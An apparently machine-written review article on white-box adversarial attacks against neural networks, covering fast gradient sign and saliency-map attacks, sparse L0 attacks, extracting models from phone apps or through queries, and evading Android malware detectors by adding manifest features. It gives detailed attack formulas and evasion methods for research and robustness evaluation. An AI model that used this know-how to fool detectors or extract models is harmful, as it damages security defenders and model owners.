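# Attacking neural networks with only their architecture and trained parameters

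## What an attacker can compute from a network's architecture and parameters

An adversarial sample, often called an adversarial example, is an input that someone has altered or built to make a trained neural network give a wrong output. In a typical case, a network labels a picture of a handwritten 0 with some stray dots as a 7, though any human reader still sees a 0. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) traces the subject back to 2004, when researchers got past linear spam filters by changing a few words in an email. About ten years later, researchers found the same weakness in deep networks for image recognition.

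Attackers in this literature differ mainly in what they know. Some have the network's architecture and parameters but none of its training data. This situation is common, because a developer who publishes a network or ships it inside a phone app reveals the architecture and parameters but can keep the training data private. Whether keeping the data private protects anyone depends on how much of an attack an attacker can carry out with the architecture and parameters alone.

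### Running and differentiating a network

A feedforward network's connections contain no cycles, so an input passes through the layers once. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds biases, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to every result. Training sets the weights and biases, which together make up the parameters, and they stay fixed afterwards. The trained network is then an ordinary mathematical function, so anyone who has its layers, activation functions, weights and biases can compute its output for any input without the training data.

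Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, give an example small enough to write out. Their toy network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, has two hidden neurons and one output neuron, and uses the logistic curve φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) throughout:

h₁ = φ(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + b₁)

h₂ = φ(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + b₂)

F = φ(w₃₁h₁ + w₃₂h₂ + b₃)

Six weights and three biases describe the whole thing, and anyone who has the nine numbers can run it on a pocket calculator. The same person can differentiate it. By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes with x₂ is

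∂F/∂x₂ = φ′(z₀) · [w₃₁ · φ′(z₁) · w₁₂ + w₃₂ · φ′(z₂) · w₂₂]

where z₁, z₂ and z₀ are the weighted sums inside h₁, h₂ and F. Every quantity on the right is either a parameter or a number that came up while running the network. No training example appears anywhere. More layers make the expression longer without adding a new kind of ingredient. (Papernot and colleagues call the full table of such derivatives, one for each pair of input and output, the forward derivative.)

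The toy network, trained on 1,000 examples of logical AND with fractional inputs rounded to 0 or 1, outputs 0.11 at the point (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). Both points round to (1, 0), for which AND is 0, so the second point is an adversarial sample, only 0.06 away from the first. The network's derivative is small wherever either input is near 0 and spikes along a narrow ridge close to these two points. An attacker can plot the derivative without the training examples and see where a small change to the input will change the output most.

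### Levels of knowledge, and goals

Papernot and colleagues sorted attackers into five levels, roughly from strongest to weakest. They considered only attacks made after training.

| Level | What the attacker holds | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and network architecture | The training set, the training algorithm and its loss function, the layers, activation functions, weights and biases | Analyse the data and simulate the network in full |
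| Network architecture | The layers, activation functions, weights and biases | Run and differentiate an exact copy |
| Training data | A surrogate dataset from the same distribution as the original, and nothing about the network | Train common kinds of network on the surrogate data and study those |
| Oracle | The ability to use the network | Choose inputs, observe the outputs, adapt the next input |
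| Samples | A fixed collection of input-output pairs | Study the pairs, with no chance to try a new input |

"Architecture" usually means only the layers and activation functions, but in the table it also includes the weights and biases, following the definition used by Papernot and colleagues. Their "network architecture" level therefore corresponds to the parameters-only attacker. They argued that this level is enough to attack any feedforward network with differentiable activation functions, whether it learned from labelled or unlabelled data. Their 2015 experiments covered only a classifier trained on labelled data, so they had not tested the claim for networks trained on unlabelled data.

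They also distinguished four goals. In confidence reduction, the attacker tries to lower the network's confidence in its output. Misclassification means getting the network to output any wrong class. In targeted misclassification, the attacker chooses the class and may use any input that the network assigns to it, including visual noise that it labels a television. Source/target misclassification is stricter because the network must assign a given input to a given class, such as labeling a particular photograph of a vehicle an ostrich.

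Later taxonomies classify attackers differently and tend to omit the parameters-only attacker. Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Their white-box attacker knows all four, while their typical gray-box attacker lacks both the data and the parameters. None of their named scenarios covers an attacker who has the parameters but not the data.

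*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2e2025), defines white-box attacks inconsistently. Its general definitions include the training data in what a white-box attacker knows, and give an attacker who has the model and its parameters but no training data as an example of gray-box. A few pages later, it describes white-box evasion as requiring knowledge of only the architecture and parameters. This second definition is more useful. Under it, a white-box attack uses the network's internals, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs or works through a substitute network. The taxonomy classifies altering the inputs to a trained network as evasion (NISTAML.022), a type of integrity violation.

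### What "without the training data" rules out

Read strictly, "only their architecture and trained parameters" means the attacker has neither the training examples nor a second dataset from the same source, because Papernot's scheme counts a surrogate dataset as a separate resource. Only attackers at the scheme's strongest level know the training algorithm and the original loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduced. Not knowing the loss function is a minor handicap, because any function that rises as the output gets worse will work, and the attacker can pick a standard one.

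An attacker who has only the architecture and parameters still knows what task the network performs. Biggio and Roli point out that someone attacking an animal classifier knows it was trained on pictures of animals, even without having seen any of those pictures.

The attacker also still needs an input to alter, unless the goal is targeted misclassification, in which case the starting point hardly matters and can be a camera image, a web search result or a blank image. Papernot and colleagues started from 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test portions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and their attack succeeded 97.05%, 97.19% and 97.05% of the time, respectively. Being in the training set evidently makes an image no easier to attack, though this comparison didn't test images from outside MNIST. Their run on a blank image is better evidence on that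 point. Starting with every pixel at zero, the algorithm produced a sample for each of the ten digit classes. A person can recognize the digit in four of them (0, 2, 3 and 5), which hints at how much information about the training images the parameters contain.

Data is more obviously useful to an attacker who wants a universal perturbation (one fixed change that works on most inputs) or who wants to know in advance how often an attack will succeed.

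### The input gradient and the one-step attack

Attacking a network uses the same calculus as training it, but changes the input instead of the parameters. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with parameters θ on input x with correct label y. In training, a developer holds x fixed, computes how J changes with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to lower J. An attacker instead keeps θ fixed and computes how J changes with each input feature, then alters the input to raise J. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing these derivatives, produces either set in one backward pass. The attacker can get y by looking at the picture or by using the network's own answer on the unaltered input.

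Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓJ stands for the input gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the input features. Each feature moves by exactly ε, upward where its derivative is positive and downward where it is negative. Close to x, the loss changes by about the sum, over all features, of the feature's change times its derivative. The method uses the sign function because, if no feature may move by more than ε, that sum is largest when every feature moves the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, however small its derivative. To steer towards a chosen class, the attacker replaces y with that class and subtracts the step.

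Such small steps can matter because their effects add up across pixels. Suppose a 28 × 28 image has the linear score s = w·x, where each of the 784 weights is either +0.05 or −0.05. If the attacker moves every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign, each pixel adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the score rises by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. If the attacker instead chooses each direction independently at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the change in score has mean zero and standard deviation 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. Matching the signs therefore changes the score by 28 times that standard deviation, even though each pixel moves by the same amount in both cases.

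Suppose a logistic curve then converts s into the probability of the class. If s starts at 2, that probability is 0.88. The aligned change, used to lower s, takes it to −1.92 and the probability to 0.13. A random change typically leaves the probability between 0.87 and 0.89.

The limits on pixel values can reduce this figure. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a pixel already at 0 can't be moved down. On an image containing only pure black and white pixels, about half the moves would be lost and the score would shift by about 1.96, still far more than random noise would shift it. Weights also tend to be smaller in networks with more inputs. Even if they shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n inputs, which keeps the effect of random noise constant, the effect of the aligned change still grows with √n. For weights of average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues give the general formula for the change as εmn.

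It is not obvious that arithmetic about a linear score should carry over to a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly so that training goes smoothly. A popular activation function, the ReLU, outputs max(0, z) and so consists of two straight pieces. Their numbers were certainly striking:

- On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a simple one-layer classifier got 99.9% of the altered test images wrong. A deeper type, the maxout network, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.
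- On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong with ε = 0.1, on images rescaled beforehand.
- For logistic regression on 3s against 7s, where the one-step attack is exactly optimal, the error rate went from 1.6% to 99%.

The fast gradient sign attack has held up better than the linear explanation for it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's main assumption directly. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each, so one can compute every boundary that a straight line between two inputs crosses. The explanation, as stated, implies that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. In the experiments they lay in different regions, and the path in the fast gradient sign direction was markedly less linear than a path in a random direction. This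 is strong evidence against the idea that networks are simply too linear. Many small aligned changes to the input can still add up to a large change in the output, because slopes can vary from region to region and still mostly push the output the same way. The attack doesn't depend on the linear explanation, since it needs only a gradient that points in a useful direction.

Biggio and Roli recount an example of how much the gradient can help an attacker. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and colleagues then evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, by following the gradient of the classifier's score. Šrndić and Laskov later used that method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable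 after all, so their original attack had been poorly suited to its target. Following the gradient can also fail, because a network's gradients may be zero or misleading even when adversarial samples exist, a condition known as gradient masking.

### Distances and budgets

Whether a perturbation is "small" depends on the distance used to measure it. The three most common distances are L∞, the largest change to any one feature; L2, the Euclidean length of the whole change; and L0, the number of features changed. The budget, ε, is the maximum size of the perturbation the attacker may use under the chosen distance.

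The linear example shows how much the three distances can differ. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1, an L2 distance of 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 and an L0 distance of 784. An attacker could shift the score by about the same amount by picking 79 suitable pixels and moving each from one end of its range to the other, since 79 × 0.05 = 3.95. This lowers L0 to 79 but raises L2 to about 8.9 and L∞ to 1, the maximum. The first change looks like faint static over the whole picture, and the second looks like scattered specks. A defence that works against attacks limited by one distance may give no protection against attacks limited by another.

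Attackers also pose the problem in two ways. Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported adversarial samples against deep networks, looked for the smallest change that alters the label. Biggio and Roli prefer to fix a budget for the size of the change, add a box constraint that keeps every feature in its legal range, and look for the most confident error within those limits. They call it a misconception that adversarial samples have to be minimal. For security they are surely right, because an attacker whose budget allows a larger change has no reason to stop at the boundary between two classes. They recommend measuring accuracy at increasing budgets, since a classifier that does better on clean inputs can do worse under attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

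Budgets are hard to compare across datasets. The ε of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST would be obvious in a photograph. They justified it by arguing that MNIST pixels are practically either ink or no ink, so people can easily read the altered digits. For their demonstration on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they used 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

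### How attackers come to hold the parameters

The easiest way to get a network's architecture and parameters is to download them. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models, which together were downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 billion times between November 2023 and March 2026. This figure suggests how routine it has become to publish weights, though it counts downloads rather than users and doesn't cover image classifiers. A developer can publish weights without releasing any of the training data.

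Attackers can also get models from phone apps. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on AI models that run on mobile devices, describes tools that unpack an app and search it for files with model extensions such as .tflite. If the developer encrypted the model, the app has to decrypt it to run it, and the attacker can then copy it from memory. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of machine learning apps left their models unprotected and 66% of the protected ones were still open to extraction.

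Models in phone formats come with backpropagation disabled, so a thief can run one but cannot immediately get gradients from it. Attackers can usually get around this. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a tool, REOM, that converted 92.6% of 244 real-world phone models back into a form with gradients. The attackers then used projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step many times and pulls the result back inside the budget after each one. This attack succeeded 89.03% of the time, against 10.23% for ordinary black-box methods. The gap depends on which black-box methods are compared, but it is a reason not to judge a phone model's safety by attacks that ignore its internals.

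Having the model is not enough to fool it on someone else's phone. Huang and colleagues stress that the phone's owner normally decides what the camera points at, so the attacker has to get the altered input in front of the camera or persuade the owner to install a doctored app. They list this delivery step as an open problem.

A disclosure rule that required a vendor to open its system to the public would give outsiders the parameters, just as theft would.

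Finally, an attacker may reconstruct the parameters by querying the network. NIST's taxonomy classifies this as a privacy attack called model extraction (NISTAML.031). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for fully connected ReLU networks, whose output bends abruptly wherever a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds a bend, queries points close to it on either side, and uses its sharpness in many directions to solve for the weights of the neuron responsible, up to sign and scale. Further queries settle the sign. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker removes its effect and starts on the next.

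Earlier attacks of this kind assumed that the attacker knew the number and width of the layers. Shen and colleagues guess the width, counting up from one neuron, and check the partial results for patterns that show whether the guess is right. For example, if the guess is too high by three, the weight vectors recovered for the following layer end in exactly three zeros. Their faster method recovered the architecture correctly and the parameters almost exactly for an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 55,000 parameters. It took around 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes on one server.

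The method needs the network's raw numerical outputs, and Shen and colleagues have not extended it to convolutional networks. Progress is slower when the attacker sees only the predicted label. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) recovers two layers and part of a third in a small network with four hidden layers. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) list electromagnetic emissions and cache timing among the other options for an attacker with physical access.

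Many extraction attacks train a substitute network to imitate the target's answers, without ever obtaining the target's parameters. Whatever the attacker then computes from the substitute's gradients has to carry over to the target. Lacking the training data is a handicap in this setting. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) reran an earlier method of this kind on CIFAR-10, using only synthetic images and labels. The substitute's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million, and it fluctuated unpredictably in between. An attacker with no real images could not tell when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues steadied the accuracy by changing how the synthetic images are generated, but the substitute is still an imitation, whereas an attacker who holds the true parameters has an exact copy from the start.

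## Changing a few pixels to turn one handwritten digit into another

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly. An attacker who has the parameters can instead change a few pixels as much as possible and leave the rest alone. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues introduced an attack of this kind, which later researchers call the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). They used it to make a classifier label almost any handwritten digit as any other digit.

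In the AND network, changing one input by 0.06 was enough to flip the answer, because the slope there averages 14. An attacker who can change only a few inputs wants to find those with steep slopes first. A plot is enough to find them when there are two inputs, but a digit image has 784 pixels and ten possible classes, which makes 7,840 slopes, so the attacker needs a way to compute and rank them.

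### Computing every slope from the parameters

These slopes, ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ for each output j and input feature i, make up the forward derivative, which mathematicians call the Jacobian of the network's function F. The attacker computes them by working through the network one layer at a time. Write H₀ for the input and Hₖ for the outputs of layer k. Each layer computes

Hₖ = fₖ(WₖHₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

where Wₖ holds the layer's weights, bₖ holds its biases and fₖ is its activation function. The chain rule then gives the rate at which those outputs change with feature i:

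∂Hₖ/∂xᵢ = fₖ′(WₖHₖ₋₁ + bₖ) × (Wₖ · ∂Hₖ₋₁/∂xᵢ)

with the × applied neuron by neuron. The attacker knows the weights, the biases and the activation function, and gets Hₖ₋₁ by running the network. That leaves ∂Hₖ₋₁/∂xᵢ, which is the same quantity for the layer before. At the input the answer is trivial: feature i changes at rate 1 with itself, and every other feature changes at rate 0. The attacker starts from that 1 and those 0s, applies the formula once per layer, and arrives at ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ.

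A made-up network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two classes, A and B, is small enough to do by hand:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + 1)

A = 3h₁ − h₂

B = −h₁ + 2h₂

At the input (0.5, 0.5), both hidden neurons output 1, so A scores 2, B scores 1, and the network classifies the input as A. Raising x₂ changes h₁ at rate −1 and h₂ at rate 1, so it changes A's score at rate 3 × (−1) − 1 = −4 and B's at rate 1 + 2 = 3. Raising x₁ changes A's score at rate 7 and B's at rate −4. An attacker who wants the classification B and can raise only one feature would therefore raise x₂. At (0.5, 1), A scores 0 and B scores 2.5, so the classification changes to B.

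The method requires differentiable activation functions, but so does ordinary training. In practice it excludes only recurrent networks, whose connections contain cycles, because the formula would have to change for them.

Papernot and colleagues overstated the difference when they called forward derivatives "much more powerful" than earlier gradient methods. Backpropagation can fill in the same table faster, because it takes one pass per output (ten for a digit classifier), whereas carrying derivatives forward takes one per input feature (784). The advantage over earlier methods is that the attacker sees each class separately. The loss gradient in the fast gradient sign method is a weighted sum of the table's rows, and the loss function fixes the weights. An attacker with the whole table can combine the rows differently.

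### From slopes to a saliency map

A saliency map scores each input feature by its influence on the output. Researchers first used such maps to visualize what a classifier responds to. Papernot and colleagues turned them into a guide for attackers. Suppose the attacker wants the network to answer t. For each pixel i, let aᵢ be the derivative of the target class t, and let bᵢ be the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes. The score for raising the pixel is

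S(X, t)[i] = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0

S(X, t)[i] = aᵢ × |bᵢ| otherwise

A pixel gets a positive score only if raising it increases the network's output for the target class and decreases the total output for the other classes. If the attacker wants to lower pixels instead, lowering the pixel must have these same two effects.

It matters which outputs the attacker differentiates. A classifier first produces one raw score per class, the logit Zⱼ, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

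Fⱼ = e^(Zⱼ) / Σₖ e^(Zₖ)

Papernot and colleagues defined the map in terms of F but computed it from the logits, because the softmax produces extreme derivatives. This choice also changes which pixels the map excludes. Probabilities sum to 1, so the other classes lose whatever the target gains, and bᵢ = −aᵢ. The score is then aᵢ², and the condition on bᵢ excludes only pixels that the condition on aᵢ already excludes. Logits have no fixed sum, so raising a pixel can increase both the target's logit and the sum of the other logits. The map excludes every pixel that does this.

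In practice, almost no single pixel meets both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and an other-class sum of 0.1, and it fails because the sum must be negative. Another has −0.5 and −6, and it fails because the target derivative must be positive. Added together, the two have 4.5 and −5.9, which meets both conditions and gives a score of 26.55. Larger groups would meet the conditions more easily, but the number of combinations grows steeply with group size.

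The full attack is a loop:

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Add up the derivatives for every pair of available pixels, and find the qualifying pair with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to their maximum value and take them off the list.
4. Stop if the network now answers t, if the number of changed pixels has reached a cap, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise go back to step 1.

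The attack changes each pixel at most once. When Papernot and colleagues changed pixels by less than the full range, the attack had to alter more of them.

The logit version is flawed because it gives weight to classes that have no chance of winning. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a pixel that adds 10 to the target's logit and 15 to the logit of the least likely class. The map rejects this pixel because of its effect on the least likely class. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with an input to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 for three classes and 0 for the rest. To reach the class at 0.49, the attacker only has to raise it above the one at 0.5, but the map gives as much weight to the classes already at 0.

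Their remedy is to multiply each rival class's derivative by its current probability. They take the weights from the derivative of the log of the target's probability,

∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) · ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σₖ Fₖ · ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

where the sum runs over every class except t. Apart from its sign, this is the gradient of the standard classification loss. Repairing the saliency map thus brings back a good part of the loss gradient that Papernot and colleagues had set out to replace. A further version also favours pixels with room to move, since a pixel that already stands at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1. Combey and colleagues found both versions faster than the original and more sparing with pixels.

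### 270,000 attempts on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a network based on LeNet, an early design for reading digits. It has two rounds of convolution and pooling, a layer of 500 neurons and ten outputs, and it labels 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. In a first trial, they took one image of each digit and tried to make the network read it as each of the other nine, with no limit on how many pixels they could change. All 90 attempts succeeded. The easiest required changing 2 pixels (0.26% of the image), and the hardest required changing 108 (13.78%).

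The main experiment used 30,000 images and nine targets for each, for a total of 270,000 attempts. Each attempt could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, or 112 pixels over 56 rounds. The attack reached the chosen class 97.10% of the time, and successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 out of 784. Each sample took less than a second. Images from the training, validation and test portions needed almost the same number of changes (4.03%, 4.01% and 4.03%). Raising the cap further hardly increased the success rate, so most of the failures seem to have happened because the search got stuck.

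Lowering pixel values, which erases ink, worked less well. Of 9,000 attempts, 64.7% succeeded, with an average change of 3.62%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that erasing ink removes information the network needs for a confident answer. It is at least as likely that the attacker simply has far fewer pixels to work with, because most of a digit image is empty background already at zero.

An image evidently doesn't need to resemble a digit for a network to classify it as one. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the blank-image experiment with attacks that make smaller changes, none of their ten results looked like a digit. Their network even labelled a completely black image 1 and a completely white one 8 before they had changed anything. So the recognizable digits that the saliency map attack drew don't establish that the parameters store pictures which the attack can read out. Those shapes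 probably appeared partly because the attack adds more ink than necessary.

### Some digits are harder to forge than others

The success rate depended on the digits. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, and images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach, while 1 and 7 were very hard. This makes sense because the attack only adds ink and a 1 contains very little. Papernot and colleagues tracked the probabilities during the attacks and found that most of the variation was in how many changes it took to stop the network from classifying the image as the original digit. After that, reaching the target took about the same number of changes for every pair of digits.

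They summarized this in a hardness measure for each source digit s and target digit t:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels changed. To estimate the integral, they ran the attack under nine caps on the share of pixels changed, between 0.3% and 38.3%, recorded τ and ε for each, and added up the area under the curve. If one cap gave 40% success with 2% of pixels changed, and the next gave 90% success with 4%, the section of the curve between them would add 0.5 × 3% = 1.5%. A pair of digits scores high when the attack succeeds only by changing many pixels.

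Hardness takes thousands of attacks to measure, so they looked for something to predict it and settled on the adversarial distance:

A(X, t) = 1 − (the share of features with a positive score in the first saliency map)

In their experiments, they counted pairs of pixels instead of single pixels. A value near 1 means hardly any pair qualifies, so the attack has few pairs to start from. They proposed rating the whole network's robustness by the smallest value over many images and targets.

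The evidence for this rating is limited to a chart of average distances for each pair of digits, which resembles the chart of hardness. Distance and hardness both come from the saliency map attack, so they measure only how hard a change is for that method. A defender who relied on them could badly overestimate the robustness of a network that other attacks can easily fool. They are more useful to an attacker, who can compute A from the parameters for many candidate images and start with the most promising.

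### Few changes, but visible ones

To test whether people could still read the altered digits, Papernot and colleagues asked 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. Participants correctly read 95.3% of unaltered images, about 90% of images with up to 14.29% of the pixels changed, and 71% of images with more changed. In the main experiment, the attack could change at most 112 of the 784 pixels, which is 14.29%, so nearly all its successes should remain legible.

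Papernot and colleagues concluded from this that people cannot perceive the changes. The study doesn't support that conclusion, because the researchers never asked participants whether an image looked altered. People can recognise a 0 with 32 bright specks as a 0 and still see the specks. Carlini and Wagner describe even their own changes as visually noticeable, though they alter at most about half as many pixels. Software can also detect the changes. Papernot and colleagues found that the squared differences between neighbouring pixels always added up to more in their adversarial samples than in ordinary digits. They warned that this might not hold in other settings, and an attacker who knew about such a check could take it into account when choosing pixels.

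Visible changes may not matter if nobody looks at the input or if specks could pass for dirt. If they do matter, the attacker can make smaller changes to more pixels. When Papernot and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 0.7 of the full range, participants read the digits as well as the originals. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) measured this tradeoff with a version of the attack that automatically selects which wrong class to target and whether to raise or lower pixels. With full-size changes, it altered an average of 14.9 pixels per MNIST image, for an L2 distance of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 per pixel, it altered 31.5 pixels, but the L2 distance dropped to 1.71, and the success rate fell only slightly, from 100% to 98.2%.

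### Larger images and stronger attacks

The number of input features limits this method, because it scores every pair of features in each round. An MNIST image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs of pixels, while a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 features and about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ pairs. Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why the method should not work on larger networks, and they were right about depth, since each extra layer only requires applying the formula once more.

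Carlini and Wagner judged that searching over pairs of pixels would take too much computation on ImageNet, and recorded the attack as failing on every image. When they dropped the pair search, the success rate fell sharply. Because the recorded failures reflect the computation the search requires, they may be unfair to the softmax version. There a pair's score is the square of its summed target derivatives, so the best pair is the two pixels with the largest derivatives, which one pass through the list can find. On digits, the logit version can be sped up too. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017), a tool for visualizing attacks, replaced the full search with a heuristic and reported comparable accuracy in less time.

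The more serious criticism is that the saliency map attack changes many more pixels than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner built an L0 attack that works in the opposite direction. It begins with permission to change every pixel, finds an adversarial sample, freezes the pixel whose change contributes least, and repeats until it can no longer succeed. The saliency map attack commits to its first choices before it knows what the later ones will be. The elimination method always has a complete solution in hand and looks for parts it can do without. This table gives the average number of pixels or features that each attack changed in their tests:

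| Attack | MNIST, easiest target | MNIST, random target | MNIST, hardest target | CIFAR-10, random target | ImageNet, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 58 | fails |
| Saliency map, softmax | 17 | 45 | 100 | 110 | fails |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 13 | 410 |

The saliency map attack still succeeded in nearly every attempt on the small images, but it changed many pixels. The average of 56 in the table is well above the 32 that Papernot and colleagues reported, partly because Carlini and Wagner set no cap on the number of changed pixels, so successes that needed many changes counted towards the average. On their network the hardest target took 180 pixels on average, which suggests that a cap of 112 would have turned many of those successes into failures. The 97.10% success rate therefore applies to one network and one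 cap. The stronger attack also shows a fourfold difference between the easiest and hardest targets, so the spread is not just a quirk of the older attack.

The table also casts doubt on the advice to differentiate the logits. The softmax version needed fewer changes than the logit version on MNIST but more on CIFAR-10. Wiyatno and Xu found the softmax version better on both datasets. When aiming at the easiest class, it changed 17.9 pixels on MNIST, compared with 52.0 for the logit version, and 15.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.2. Their networks were trained on another network's probabilities, which may explain some of the disagreement with the table.

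The older attack's remaining advantage is speed. Combey and colleagues used it to generate nine MNIST samples in two seconds on a laptop with two processor cores, and their weighted versions ran more than 50 times faster than Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner reported that their attack was only 2 to 10 times slower than the original saliency map attack, after they had made the standard code for the saliency map attack 50 times faster. The difference matters little to an attacker altering one picture, but it might matter to someone who needs hundreds of thousands of samples, for instance to test a network thoroughly.

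Newer attacks have narrowed even that advantage. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, assume an attacker with the architecture and trained parameters, and replace the count of changed features with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can minimize:

L0(δ) ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to the sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. Minimizing this alone tends to leave tiny changes on every feature, so after each step the attack resets all changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold whenever the current image fools the network and lowers it otherwise. Unlike the saliency map attack, it can withdraw a change that has stopped being useful.

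Cinà and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks, three of them trained to resist attacks. The median number of features changed was between 3 and 23, and each image took about one to six seconds. They counted any wrong label as a success, which is much easier than reaching a chosen class, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 32 pixels on MNIST. The results still show that large images don't protect networks from attacks that change few features.

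Direct comparisons between the oldest and newest methods are scarce. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks by how close each came to the smallest change that any of them could find. σ-zero led the L0 ranking with 98.4% of the best possible score on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. Some of the same researchers developed both σ-zero and the benchmark, but its lead was wide, with the runner-up on CIFAR-10 scoring 85.3%. *AttackBench* lists the saliency map attack but gives no L0 score for it. *SegPAR* (2026), a paper on attacking image segmentation, includes the saliency map attack among the "early methods". The attack is clearly obsolete for judging how robust a network is, because a network that resists it may still be fooled by an attack that needs a third as many pixels.

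### Hiding malware by adding features

Almost any combination of pixel values is still an image, but many changes to a program would break it. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted the saliency map attack to detectors of malicious Android apps. They trained their own detectors on DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps. They represented each app as a list of 545,333 zeros and ones that record, for example, whether it asks to use the camera or contains a particular network address.

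The attacker wants a malicious app to pass as harmless and still work as intended. Grosse and colleagues therefore allowed the attack only to add features, and only in the app's manifest, a file that declares the app's components and the permissions it requests. They argued that adding a line to this file doesn't change how the app behaves. They also limited the attack to 20 additions.

In each round, the attack computes the derivative of the probability of "harmless" with respect to each feature it may add, then switches on the feature with the largest derivative. With two classes whose probabilities sum to 1, anything that raises the probability of "harmless" lowers that of "malicious" by the same amount. The saliency map therefore reduces to a single derivative for each feature, and the attack doesn't have to search over pairs. The roughly 234,000 manifest features would make about 27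 billion pairs. Derivatives describe only tiny changes, but a feature has to jump from 0 to 1. The digit attack made the same approximation when it pushed pixels to their maximum, and both attacks limit the error by recomputing the derivatives after every change.

The attack fooled the detectors on 35% to 84% of the malicious apps they had previously caught, depending on the network, and added 10.5 to 17.8 features on average. Against a design with two layers of 200 neurons, which Grosse and colleagues considered the best compromise between missed malware and false alarms, it succeeded on 63% to 69% when malware made up 30% to 50% of each training batch. These rates are well below 97%, but the attack could only add features, could choose from fewer than half of them, and could make at most 20 changes. The average malicious app had only 62 of the 545,333 features, so the limit allowed the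 attacker to add about a third as many again.

The attacker starts from their own malicious app and needs no training examples. They do need a list of which input position stands for which permission or component, whereas an attacker on an image classifier already knows what the inputs stand for. The weights and biases alone don't supply this list, so it makes sense to count the features as a separate item of knowledge, as Biggio and Roli do. The list would also reveal part of the training data, since more than half of the positions stand for network addresses found in the collected apps.

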